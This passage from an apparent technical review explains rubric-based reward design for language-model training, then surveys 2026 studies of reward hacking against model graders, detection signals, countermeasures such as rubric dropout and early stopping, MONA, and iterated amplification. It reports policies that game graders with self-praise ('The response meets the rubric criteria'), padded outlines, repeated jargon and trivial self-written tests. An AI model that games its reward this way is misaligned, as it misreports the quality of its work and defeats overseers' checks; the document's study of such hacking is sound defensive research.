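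The experiment also doesn't show that a strict pass is necessary. The paper's own method rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that fails the group, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on appropriateness, and a version with partial credit scored 36.3. In all the better methods, the grader judged related criteria together. The policies trained with them still scored far below the untrained model's 54.1, though the untrained model met fewer of the detailed criteria.

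A weighted sum is harmful on some tasks but not others. In similar runs, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing. On a test of research questions, where breadth is part of the aim, the policy trained on a weighted sum scored 62.9, compared with 61.1 for the policy trained on the paper's method.

Some criteria depend on others in a particular order. For example, explaining why the boiling point falls is worth little if the answer then draws the wrong conclusion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents such dependencies as a graph and adjusts each criterion's score before adding the scores together. A person or model has to work out the dependencies for every rubric, and any mistakes in the graph make the reward less accurate.

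### Trade-offs that no weights can select

Changing the weights can't always produce the balance a developer wants. Suppose a policy can write three kinds of answer, with these hypothetical scores:

| Answer | Relevance | Completeness | Equal-weight average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Exhaustive | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

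The balanced answer is a reasonable choice because no other answer beats it on both criteria, but no pair of weights gives it the highest score. If relevance has weight w and completeness has 1 − w, the terse answer scores 0.2 + 0.7w and the exhaustive one scores 0.9 − 0.7w. At least one of these scores is always 0.55 or more, while the balanced answer always scores 0.5.

On a plot of the two scores, each pair of weights defines a set of parallel straight lines, and maximising the weighted sum means moving the line outwards until it touches the last available point. If the available points curve inwards between two extremes, that last point is always an extreme. Maximising the lower of the two scores does select the balanced answer, as does requiring at least 0.4 on both criteria.

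A policy could also choose at random between terse and exhaustive answers and average 0.55 on each criterion, which looks better than 0.5. But each user gets only one answer, and it will either omit most of what they need or bury it. In Wu and colleagues' runs, the middle relevance weight produced intermediate answers, so this problem doesn't arise for every pair of conflicting criteria. A developer can check for it by trying several weights. If the policy jumps from one extreme to the other, finer adjustments won't help.

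### Thresholds

A threshold separates what an answer must do from what would merely improve it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels some criteria essential and multiplies the weighted sum by a gate:

reward = gate × Σₖ wₖsₖ

where sₖ is the score on criterion k, from 0 to 1. The gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. Otherwise it is 1. A second gate removes the reward for faults such as repetition loops or mixed languages. In the earlier rubric example, the wrong boiling-water answer got 0.42 through completeness and relevance. With accuracy marked as essential, it would get 0.

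In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared thresholds with changes in weight. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics, and in a run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7B model exceeded the limit.

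Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better, because the policy no longer lost correct answers by shortening them. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% under the researchers' own training method. The share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still well below the 85.6% before training.

A gate gives no training signal when every sampled answer fails it, so it suits requirements that the policy already meets some of the time. Developers can instead set a limit on an average, such as average harm. They subtract a penalty for harmful answers and increase the penalty while average harm is above the limit. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that Liu and colleagues cite, adjusts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness during training. A limit on the average gives a smoother signal than a gate, but it can allow some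 very bad answers if the rest are good enough.

### What normalisation does to the sum

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many of these experiments use, doesn't train on the combined reward directly. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A = (R − mean)/standard deviation

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes an answer more or less likely.

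Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two answers in each group. For one prompt, the first answer meets neither criterion and the second meets one, so their totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. For another prompt, the first answer meets neither criterion and the second meets both, so the totals are 0 and 2. The mean is 1, the standard deviation is 1.41, and the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71. The better answer therefore gets the same advantage whether it meets one criterion or both.

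GDPO normalises each reward within the group, then adds the results. For totals of 0 and 1, only one reward differs between the answers, and the advantages are ±0.71. For totals of 0 and 2, both rewards contribute ±0.71, so the advantages are ±1.41. A second normalisation, across all the prompts in a batch, keeps the advantages at a similar scale when developers add more rewards.

Adding the rewards before normalising them also hides which criteria an answer met. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that two answers with the same weighted sum get the same advantage under GRPO, however different their scores on the separate criteria. Normalising each reward separately usually avoids this. An exception is when three answers each meet exactly one of two criteria, and the first two meet the same one. The two normalised rewards are then exact opposites, so they cancel if the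 criteria have equal weights. Liu and colleagues use this example but say that GDPO gives the answers non-zero advantages, which is true only if the weights differ.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also separate totals of 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was learning to call software tools in a required format. The model formatted 0% of its output correctly, compared with 76.3% with ordinary GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. Its average accuracy was 29.3%, compared with 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO.

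Results on maths were more mixed than the paper's claim of consistent improvement suggests. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.8% on AIME before training, 23.1% after training with GRPO and 29.4% after training with GDPO. GDPO mostly prevented a loss of accuracy while reducing the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%. With larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate on several of the other tests. On coding tasks with three rewards, the two methods passed about the same share of test cases, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

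### Rescaling can amplify grading errors

Programs calculated all of GDPO's rewards in these experiments, so the results don't show how well it would work with a model's less reliable grades. Normalising each criterion separately gives unusual verdicts more influence. If four of eight answers meet a criterion, each success gets about +0.94, but if only one does, it gets about +2.5. This helps when the policy has succeeded at something difficult. But if all eight answers meet the criterion and the grader wrongly fails one, that answer gets about −2.5, the same as if it had really been the only failure.

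*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related result for ordinary GRPO. When the rewards for a prompt vary little, dividing by their standard deviation makes the training update noisier. GDPO divides once per criterion, so it can probably amplify noise in more places, although its final step limits the overall scale. A developer could choose not to normalise any criterion on which fewer than, say, two answers differ from the rest, but this would ignore some rare successes.

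Even without normalisation, equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies graders whose score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It defines a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that meet the criterion minus the average score of answers that don't. If accuracy has a gain of 30 and relevance a gain of 10, accuracy has three times the influence in a plain sum, only because the grader's scores for it are further apart.

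Rescaling every criterion to the same gain is the obvious correction, but it made rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it, even using true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have for every answer. The share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing by a small gain had also enlarged the random error in that criterion's scores. Their alternative limits how far any single criterion can separate two answers, and it ranked answers better than the other methods they tested. They counted a ranking as correct if answers meeting more criteria ranked higher, which is useful only if the criteria are equally important.

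Normalisation doesn't solve the problem of overlapping criteria either. If a rubric has separate criteria for whether an answer is clear and whether it is easy to follow, adding the scores counts nearly the same quality twice. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts for correlations between rewards and can be combined with GDPO, but it then multiplies the whole training signal by one number, which changes the size of the update without removing the double counting. The developer has to merge the two criteria or reduce their weights.

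### Who chooses the weights

Wu and colleagues fixed the weight on accuracy at 0.5, tried weights from 0 to 0.5 for the other two rewards, and kept a combination that let all three rewards rise during training. This is evidence that the policy could learn from all three rewards together, but not that a user would accept four false sentences in exchange for one true one.

Fan and colleagues also list weights that come from rubric writers, human preference data, correlations between criteria, and rules that change the weights during training. Rubric writers can give reasons for their choices, which others can challenge. But a weight of 5 doesn't mean much until the writer has seen how answers rank under it. Automatic rules can use the policy's latest outputs, but they may base weights on something other than importance. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that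 gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ, and it did worse than leaving the weights unchanged. Such a rule would give little weight to an essential safety requirement that every answer already meets.

Shahriari, Som and Song (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, score answers without giving each criterion a fixed number of points. Their method is based on exam scoring, where a correct answer to a hard question is stronger evidence of a student's ability than a correct answer to an easy one. A network predicts each criterion's difficulty and how well it distinguishes good answers from bad, and the method uses these predictions to estimate an answer's overall quality from its pattern of verdicts. On hard medical and science criteria, it scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO. The method assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying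 quality, which is doubtful for relevance and completeness, since improving one can lower the other.

Preference data offers a more direct test. The developer shows people pairs of answers, records each answer's scores, and finds the weights that best predict the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σₖ wₖ[sₖ(A) − sₖ(B)])

where σ is the same function that turns reward differences into preference probabilities in RLHF. The pairs need to include real conflicts, such as a brief correct answer against a thorough one with a mistake. Otherwise the data can't show how people trade one quality against another. They also need to include serious failures, even if the current policy seldom produces them. If none of the answers recommends a dangerous drug, the fitted weight for avoiding dangerous drugs could be anything.

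People won't all make the same trade-offs, so the fitted weights will reflect whoever did the comparing. Some requirements shouldn't depend on average preferences, and these are better as thresholds that a named person or team sets and defends. For the rest, the developer can translate the proposed weights back into choices people can judge, such as whether the extra sentence about pasta should be enough to rank a wrong answer above a right one.

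## Detecting and limiting reward hacking against the model's own grades

Once the developer has chosen the weights, training pushes the combined score as high as it can. A grader that was accurate on the untrained policy's answers can fail on the trained policy's answers, because the policy learns to write what the grader overrates. Four studies from 2026 measured this failure in rubric-based grading. Each used a separate model as the grader, so none tested strict self-evaluation, but a policy is unlikely to grade itself more reliably.

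### How training finds a grader's mistakes

Suppose a grader wrongly gives full marks to 5% of faulty answers, and a policy writes 64 faulty answers to a hard question. If the grading errors are independent, the chance that at least one faulty answer gets full marks is

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96

A developer who keeps the top-scoring answer will almost always select a faulty answer that has full marks. Cutting the error rate to 1% lowers the chance of this only to 47%. Lowering the chance to 5% would require an error rate of about 1 in 1,250.

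The problem is smaller when the policy often answers correctly. If half of the 64 answers are right and the grader passes all of those, about 5% of the answers with full marks are faulty. If only a tenth are right, that share rises to about 31%. The same grader is therefore much less trustworthy on hard questions, where developers most need a substitute for human judgement.

Real grading errors aren't independent, because they usually depend on some feature of the answer, such as a closing sentence that describes the answer as complete. If that feature is rare, most batches of 64 won't contain it, so 96% may be too high for a single question. But training repeats the search thousands of times and reinforces the answers that score well. Suppose one of 16 sampled answers has the feature and wrongly scores 1, while the others score 0. Under GRPO, that answer gets an advantage of +3.75 and each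 of the others gets −0.25, so the next batch is more likely to contain the feature. A grading error too rare to show up in a check of a few hundred answers can end up affecting most of the policy's answers.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Mahmoud and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B using two graders that looked fairly similar in testing. On medical criteria that experts had labelled, GPT-4o-mini scored a macro F1 of 0.763 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.802. On science criteria, they scored 0.745 and 0.801 respectively.

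Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. The researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the last checkpoint and calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel models rejected) / (weight of all new credits)

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The two graders differed by about four points in the medical test but by more than 40 points in training. The rate rose by about 25 points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

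Some of the rise could come from real improvement running out, since errors then make up a larger share of the new credits even if their number stays the same. The disagreements with GPT-OSS-120B may not all be hacking either, because when judged against expert labels, the panel's unanimous rejections were hardly more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B's own verdicts.

But the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts also got worse on HealthBench, an outside test. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its improvement. The policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

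Yang and colleagues, who introduced rubric dropout, found a larger decline. They trained Qwen3-8B on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts (the proxy score) and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade answers to separate benchmarks every 20 steps (the gold score). On difficult HealthBench questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell while the proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score was 21.5 points below its peak at step 600.

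The gap widened, whereas it would have stayed roughly constant if Claude were only a stricter grader. Claude could also have begun to misjudge the newer answers, but this seems unlikely given what they contained. Late in training, every science answer ran to the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists.

### Correct grading of an incomplete rubric

A policy can also exploit flaws in the rubric, even if the grader makes no mistakes. Yang and colleagues include a rubric for a question about when children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One criterion requires the answer to use each of two synonyms for the injury at least twice. Another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A grader that applies these criteria perfectly will reward repetition and jargon.

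Mahmoud and colleagues measured this effect with their stronger medical grader. The three panel models preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

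The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, but went from meeting 51.6% of the second kind to meeting 49.6%.

The comparison without the rubric favoured the original policy's shorter answers, though, because the judges were instructed to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but a panel of doctors might have preferred the original by a smaller margin.

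### Which biases training finds first

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which mistakes the grader makes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting biases on purpose. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

reward = normal rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a particular feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The features were certain words, a fixed three-part format, polite or reassuring closing phrases, and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with one bias at a time on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges.

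Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated its start to the step when the planted bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

| Planted bias | Dataset | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
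|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |

Features that good answers already contained became a problem sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. The table also shows that short trial runs can miss a problem, since a developer who stopped checking after 400 steps would have concluded that self-praise was harmless.

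Training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A general benchmark could have missed this kind of damage. The policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers, up slightly from 10.3 before training, but its score on a strict test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7.

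### Credit for claiming to be correct

Self-praise also appears when nobody deliberately rewards it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained Qwen2.5 models on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the grader. In one setup, the policy first imitated answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score. The policy then trained on the rubric with reinforcement learning.

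After 600 steps, one answer to a request for a physics derivation described the derivation, claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." It got full marks. A differently trained policy wrote out actual formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

A keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first policy's 4,096 answers for language like this. The researchers then had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote the text that supported each credit for content. The average score over all the answers fell from 0.830 to 0.422. A script then removed credits whose quotations were missing, were only headings or merely asked for an answer, which lowered the average to 0.404.

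The grader could therefore recognise most of the empty answers, but its original prompt asked only for a list of true or false verdicts. The request for quotations and the warning about empty claims were added together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Wang, Shi and colleagues also tried preparing the policy by having the larger model's probabilities guide the policy's own answers word by word, so it never copied a complete answer. The keyword search flagged only 1.7% of the resulting policy's answers, and regrading those lowered its average score from 0.894 to 0.889. This small drop is weak evidence that the answers were honest, because regrading 1.7% of answers could lower the average by at most about 0.017. The low flag rate is better evidence, but the search detects only phrases on the researchers' list.

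That limitation matters because the hack can change form. In another run, the larger model was told to write a complete answer but wasn't asked to maximise its score. The policy later began to write outlines, with lines such as "Discuss the performance implications", instead of explanations. An outline about why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting scored 30 out of 30. Regrading the flagged outlines lowered that policy's average from 0.677 to 0.362.

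### One model as author and judge

An earlier experiment is closer to strict self-evaluation and involved no training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge 23 college application essays and rewrite them using its own feedback, repeating this five times for each essay. The judge's scores rose sharply, while scores from human annotators using the same rubric rose less and fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept improving.

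The judge's scores diverged from human scores when the author and judge saw the same number of previous rounds. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant. Another copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay alone also scored it much as people did. The shared conversation may have led both the author and the judge to misread the rubric in the same way.

GPT-4 still gave higher scores than people did, but its scores and theirs didn't move in opposite directions. The experiment used only 23 starting essays and two models that are now old, so it is better evidence that the two sets of scores can move in opposite directions than of how often they do.

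### Signs to watch

The most direct sign of reward hacking is a widening gap between the training grader's scores and those of a grader from another model family. The change in the gap matters more than its size, and people still need to check some of the disagreements.

Longer answers are easy to detect but hard to interpret. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answers grew to about four times their original length with the weaker grader and nearly three times with the stronger one. A developer who sees this should check whether the number of false claims is also rising.

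Searching for self-praise also takes little effort, but a fixed list of phrases will miss new forms of it, as it would have missed the outlines. Comparing early and late answers can reveal patterns that are not on the list. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that does this from training logs, without access to the planted biases. Its best version estimated the onset of hacking to within 20 steps on average, although it was 82 steps late on the format bias. A simpler monitor that checked 16 checkpoints separately missed three of the six cases. All six test runs contained hacking, so they can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate.

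When many answers receive full marks, the questions may be easy or the grader may have stopped distinguishing between answers. For Wang, Shi and colleagues' self-praising policy, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of groups. Reading the answers in a few of these groups should show which explanation is right.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a sign that needs no outside grader. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then calculate how probable those answers are with and without the rubric in the prompt:

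Δ = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt, rubric)], per token

As Δ rises towards zero, the policy writes more like it would if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weaker grader, Δ levelled off or fell when the panel's score did, while the training score kept rising. But Δ can't measure what the rubric leaves out. With the stronger grader, it kept improving even though the panel preferred the original policy when judging without the rubric.

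### What the countermeasures achieve

The table compares five countermeasures. Gold scores are for Qwen3-8B, and late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Countermeasure | Measured effect | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop about half the criteria at random at each step | Late gold score rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science | No extra grading | Yang and colleagues |
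| Stop when the gold score peaks | 31.2% instead of a late score of 28.2% in medicine; 67.5% instead of 50.4% in science | Periodic grading by a model that costs at least 20 times as much per token | Yang and colleagues |
| Train on a stronger, separate grader | Final HealthBench score of about 0.32 instead of 0.28 | More expensive grading of every answer | Mahmoud and colleagues |
| Require quotations and ignore claims of correctness | Average score of a self-praising policy fell from 0.830 to 0.404 | Longer replies from the grader | Wang, Shi and colleagues |
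| Hide earlier drafts from the judge | Scores stayed close to people's | None; prompts are shorter | Pan, He and colleagues |

Early stopping helped more than dropout in these runs. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a gold score about 10 points above dropout's late average. That peak slightly overstates the true score because it is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, but noise is unlikely to explain a 10-point difference. The two methods also work together, since the dropout run peaked at 69.8%. The training score can't be used to decide when to stop, because in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs it peaked at or near the last checkpoint, even when quality had already begun to fall.

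Dropout makes the reward for a trick less dependable without lowering its average. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped. An answer that leads its group by 6 points on one criterion keeps either all of its lead or none of it. An answer that leads by 1 point on each of six criteria keeps a lead of 2 to 4 points about 78% of the time. Both keep 3 points on average, but the second gives training a steadier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

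The evidence for dropout is stronger in science than in medicine. In science, dropout raised the late gold score at all three model sizes. In medicine, the largest gain came from a 4-billion-parameter policy that scored 26.2% with dropout and 23.2% without, but a second dropout run with the same settings scored 23.1%. Most other settings had only one run.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because one copy can keep rewarding a trick after another is dropped. If three criteria reward the same behavior, dropping each with a 50% chance removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while dropping them as a block removes them half the time. Block dropout did better than ordinary dropout in all six of the paper's main comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But for the repeated medical runs, the comparison uses the later pair, and ordinary dropout did better in the earlier pair. Developers should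 also exempt essential safety criteria from dropout, as Yang and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test this.

Requiring quotations worked for regrading finished answers, but that study didn't train a policy against the stricter grader. Such a policy might learn to write false statements that are easy to quote. The test of hiding earlier drafts has a similar limitation. The copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay alone had no influence on the rewriting, so the experiment didn't test whether rewriting guided by its grades would exploit its mistakes.

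Using a stronger grader is the most general of these measures, but it moves away from self-evaluation and may not undo a hack the policy has already learned. It also can't fix a bad rubric. With the stronger grader, the panel's preference for the original policy shrank in both domains but did not disappear.

### Approving each step in advance

Some reward hacks take more than one step. If a policy writes a rubric and then an answer that is graded with it, training on the total reward encourages the policy to write an easy rubric. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studied the equivalent problem in programming. A policy based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a task and then wrote a program. In the first step, the policy earned a reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Those tests then helped determine the reward for the program.

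Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus the rewards that follow:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

Here sᵢ is the situation at step i, aᵢ is the action, and γ determines how much later rewards count. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

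r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + approval(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Suppose trivial tests and thorough tests both earn 1 for being correct, and the program then scores 1 on the trivial tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. With γ = 1, ordinary training gives the trivial tests a total of 2 and the thorough ones 1.6, so it favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the program's score has no effect on how the policy learns to write tests. If the overseer gives the trivial tests an approval of 0.1 and the thorough ones 0.9, the totals are 1.1 and 1.9, so training favours thorough tests.

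In the experiment, with ten random seeds for each method, ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivial to pass, for example because every test had the same expected output. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the separate tests.

The overseer has to give approval without seeing what the action leads to. If approval depends on the outcome, the policy can again get more reward by setting up an easy success later. This rules out outcome-based step scores like Math-Shepherd's. It also means the policy won't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems, and did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.

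MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. A sentence that praises the answer can earn undeserved approval immediately, and the policy is still rewarded for anything that makes the overseer too optimistic. Letting the policy explain its actions to the overseer can make this worse.

With self-evaluation, the overseer is the policy or a close copy of it. If the model writes its own rubric for the boiling-water question, MONA keeps it from being rewarded later for choosing an easy criterion such as "mentions altitude", but the model can still approve a criterion that contains its own mistake.

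## How iterated amplification builds a training signal, and where self-evaluation enters it

Iterated amplification is meant to give the overseer an advantage over the policy by splitting each question into easier ones that copies of the model can answer. When the question is about the quality of an answer, the procedure is a kind of fine-grained self-evaluation.

### The 2018 algorithm

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model in training X. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the person working with several copies of X. Training runs four processes at the same time:

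1. The person takes a question Q and asks a subquestion Q₁ that would help. X answers it with A₁. After a fixed number k of these exchanges, the person answers Q, and the computer stores the whole record (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict the person's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes the person's place and works with copies of X to answer many more questions.
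4. X learns to give the answers from step 3 directly, without any subquestions.

X starts out answering at random, so at first the person can only answer questions they could handle alone. X learns those answers. The person can then leave the easy parts of slightly harder questions to X, and X learns the harder answers too. Each training example requires splitting a question only once, because X has already learned to answer the parts.

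One example from the 2018 tasks is permutation powering, which can be pictured as 64 lockers, each containing a slip with a different locker number. The task is to find the locker reached by starting at a given locker and following 13 slips. H asks X where six slips lead, asks again from that locker, and then looks up one more slip. If X can already follow six slips, it can learn to follow 13 from the combined answer, and then help H with 26 or 27. Nobody gives X the correct answer for 13 slips. The only outside information is the number on each single slip, which a program provides on request.

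### Results on five tasks

In all five tasks, a hand-written program played the part of H.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where do k slips lead? | Follow half the slips, then half again | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | Find the values of its two inputs, then look up the result | 6,000 |
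| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs matching a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0 and with 1, then add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one point from another in a network of one-way links? | Find the first step, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |

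The researchers compared amplification with supervised learning on the correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest increase in training steps. It used about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X had to produce the answers X learned from. The experiment met OpenAI's stated aim of matching supervised learning with less information.

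The amplified system was always more accurate than X alone, as expected when X is imitating it. It was slightly less accurate than X was on questions one level easier, because it needed X to answer several of those easier questions correctly. For example, if X follows six slips correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, two calls in a row both succeed about 96% of the time.

The shortest-path task already contained a simple form of self-evaluation. To find a good first step, H took X's suggestion and an alternative, either a second suggestion from X or a random neighbouring point. If both were valid steps, H asked X for their distances and kept the closer one. X's distance estimates therefore improved its choice of steps, which in turn improved its distance estimates.

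These tasks leave out the hardest parts of the proposal. The program always split questions correctly, so the results don't show whether people can split a question about a research paper, or whether a model could learn to imitate them. Training also needed few calls to H partly because the program was so regular, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more. The training questions have to include every kind of subquestion H might ask. That was easy to arrange for lockers, but for open-ended work the developer would have to construct all those kinds of questions.

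### Splitting an evaluation

Christiano and colleagues also sketched an example of evaluation, comparing two designs for a public transit system. A person could ask about usefulness, cost and risks, and then split each of these further, for instance by asking how useful each design is on particular routes or for particular groups of passengers. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable, and the researchers hoped X would learn these along with the facts.

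The same approach works for a literature review. Suppose the policy has written a review of research on cooking at high altitude, with 40 references and 120 sentences that cite them. The question "How good is this review?" could split like this:

- Are the sources real?
  - For each reference, does a library catalogue list a work with this title and these authors?
- Does each source support the sentence that cites it?
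  - What does the sentence claim?
  - Which passage in the source bears on that claim?
  - Does the passage support it?
- Is anything missing?
  - Which topics should the review cover?
  - For each topic, does the review leave out important work?

With ten topics, the total is 40 + 3 × 120 + 1 + 10 = 411 questions. No copy of the model has to read all 40 papers, and 360 of the questions concern only one sentence and the source it cites. After some rounds of training, X may be able to judge in one step whether a source supports a sentence, which would remove 240 of the 411 questions. If it learns to judge whole reviews in one step, that judgement can become one small part of a larger evaluation, such as deciding whether a research proposal is worth funding.

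The answers at the bottom of the tree can become several rewards. Suppose the catalogue lists 39 of the 40 references, sources support 114 of the 120 sentences, and the review covers 7 of the 10 topics adequately. The developer could train on three separate rewards of 0.975, 0.95 and 0.7 instead of combining them into one. The developer can also attach the verdicts on references and sentences to the words they concern, as in segment-level training, but the verdict on missing topics applies to the whole review.

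Alternatively, the person can look at all three results and give one overall grade, which allows for exceptions that fixed weights don't. If the one invented source supports the review's main conclusion, the review may be worthless, even though a score of 0.975 looks excellent. The person can also see that three of the six unsupported sentences cite the invented source, so one fault accounts for four failed checks. But a single grade doesn't show which sentences to change. A developer could use the overall grade to set the size of the reward and the detailed verdicts to decide which sentences it affects.

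### Distillation by imitation or by reinforcement

The amplified system can train X in two ways. In imitation, the amplified system writes a review and X learns to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning, X writes the review, the amplified system grades it, and training makes highly graded reviews more likely. The 2018 experiments used imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward function.

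The Alignment Forum post by William_S (2019), *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, sets out the reinforcement version. X samples an answer a to question Q, and training changes X's weights in proportion to

g(a) × ∇ log p(a | Q)

Here g(a) is the amplified system's answer to "How good is a as an answer to Q?" and p(a | Q) is the probability that X gives to a. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes a more likely, and better grades produce larger changes. With several rewards, g(a) can be a weighted sum of the grades for each criterion.

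In the comments, the researcher Rohin Shah describes writing an answer as a series of actions, one per word. In standard RLHF, the reward comes only after the last word. Evaluating each sentence separately provides rewards along the way, so the evaluation tree helps with training as well as judging.

William_S argued that imitation and reinforcement would produce the same answers given unlimited computation. However, in his version of imitation, the amplified system grades many sampled answers and X learns to output the best one. Shah and another commenter, Wei Dai, objected that this is really a form of optimisation. Ordinary imitation copies whatever the amplified system answers, even if that system considered only a few possibilities. William_S replied that he meant a person who was free to search through many answers in this way.

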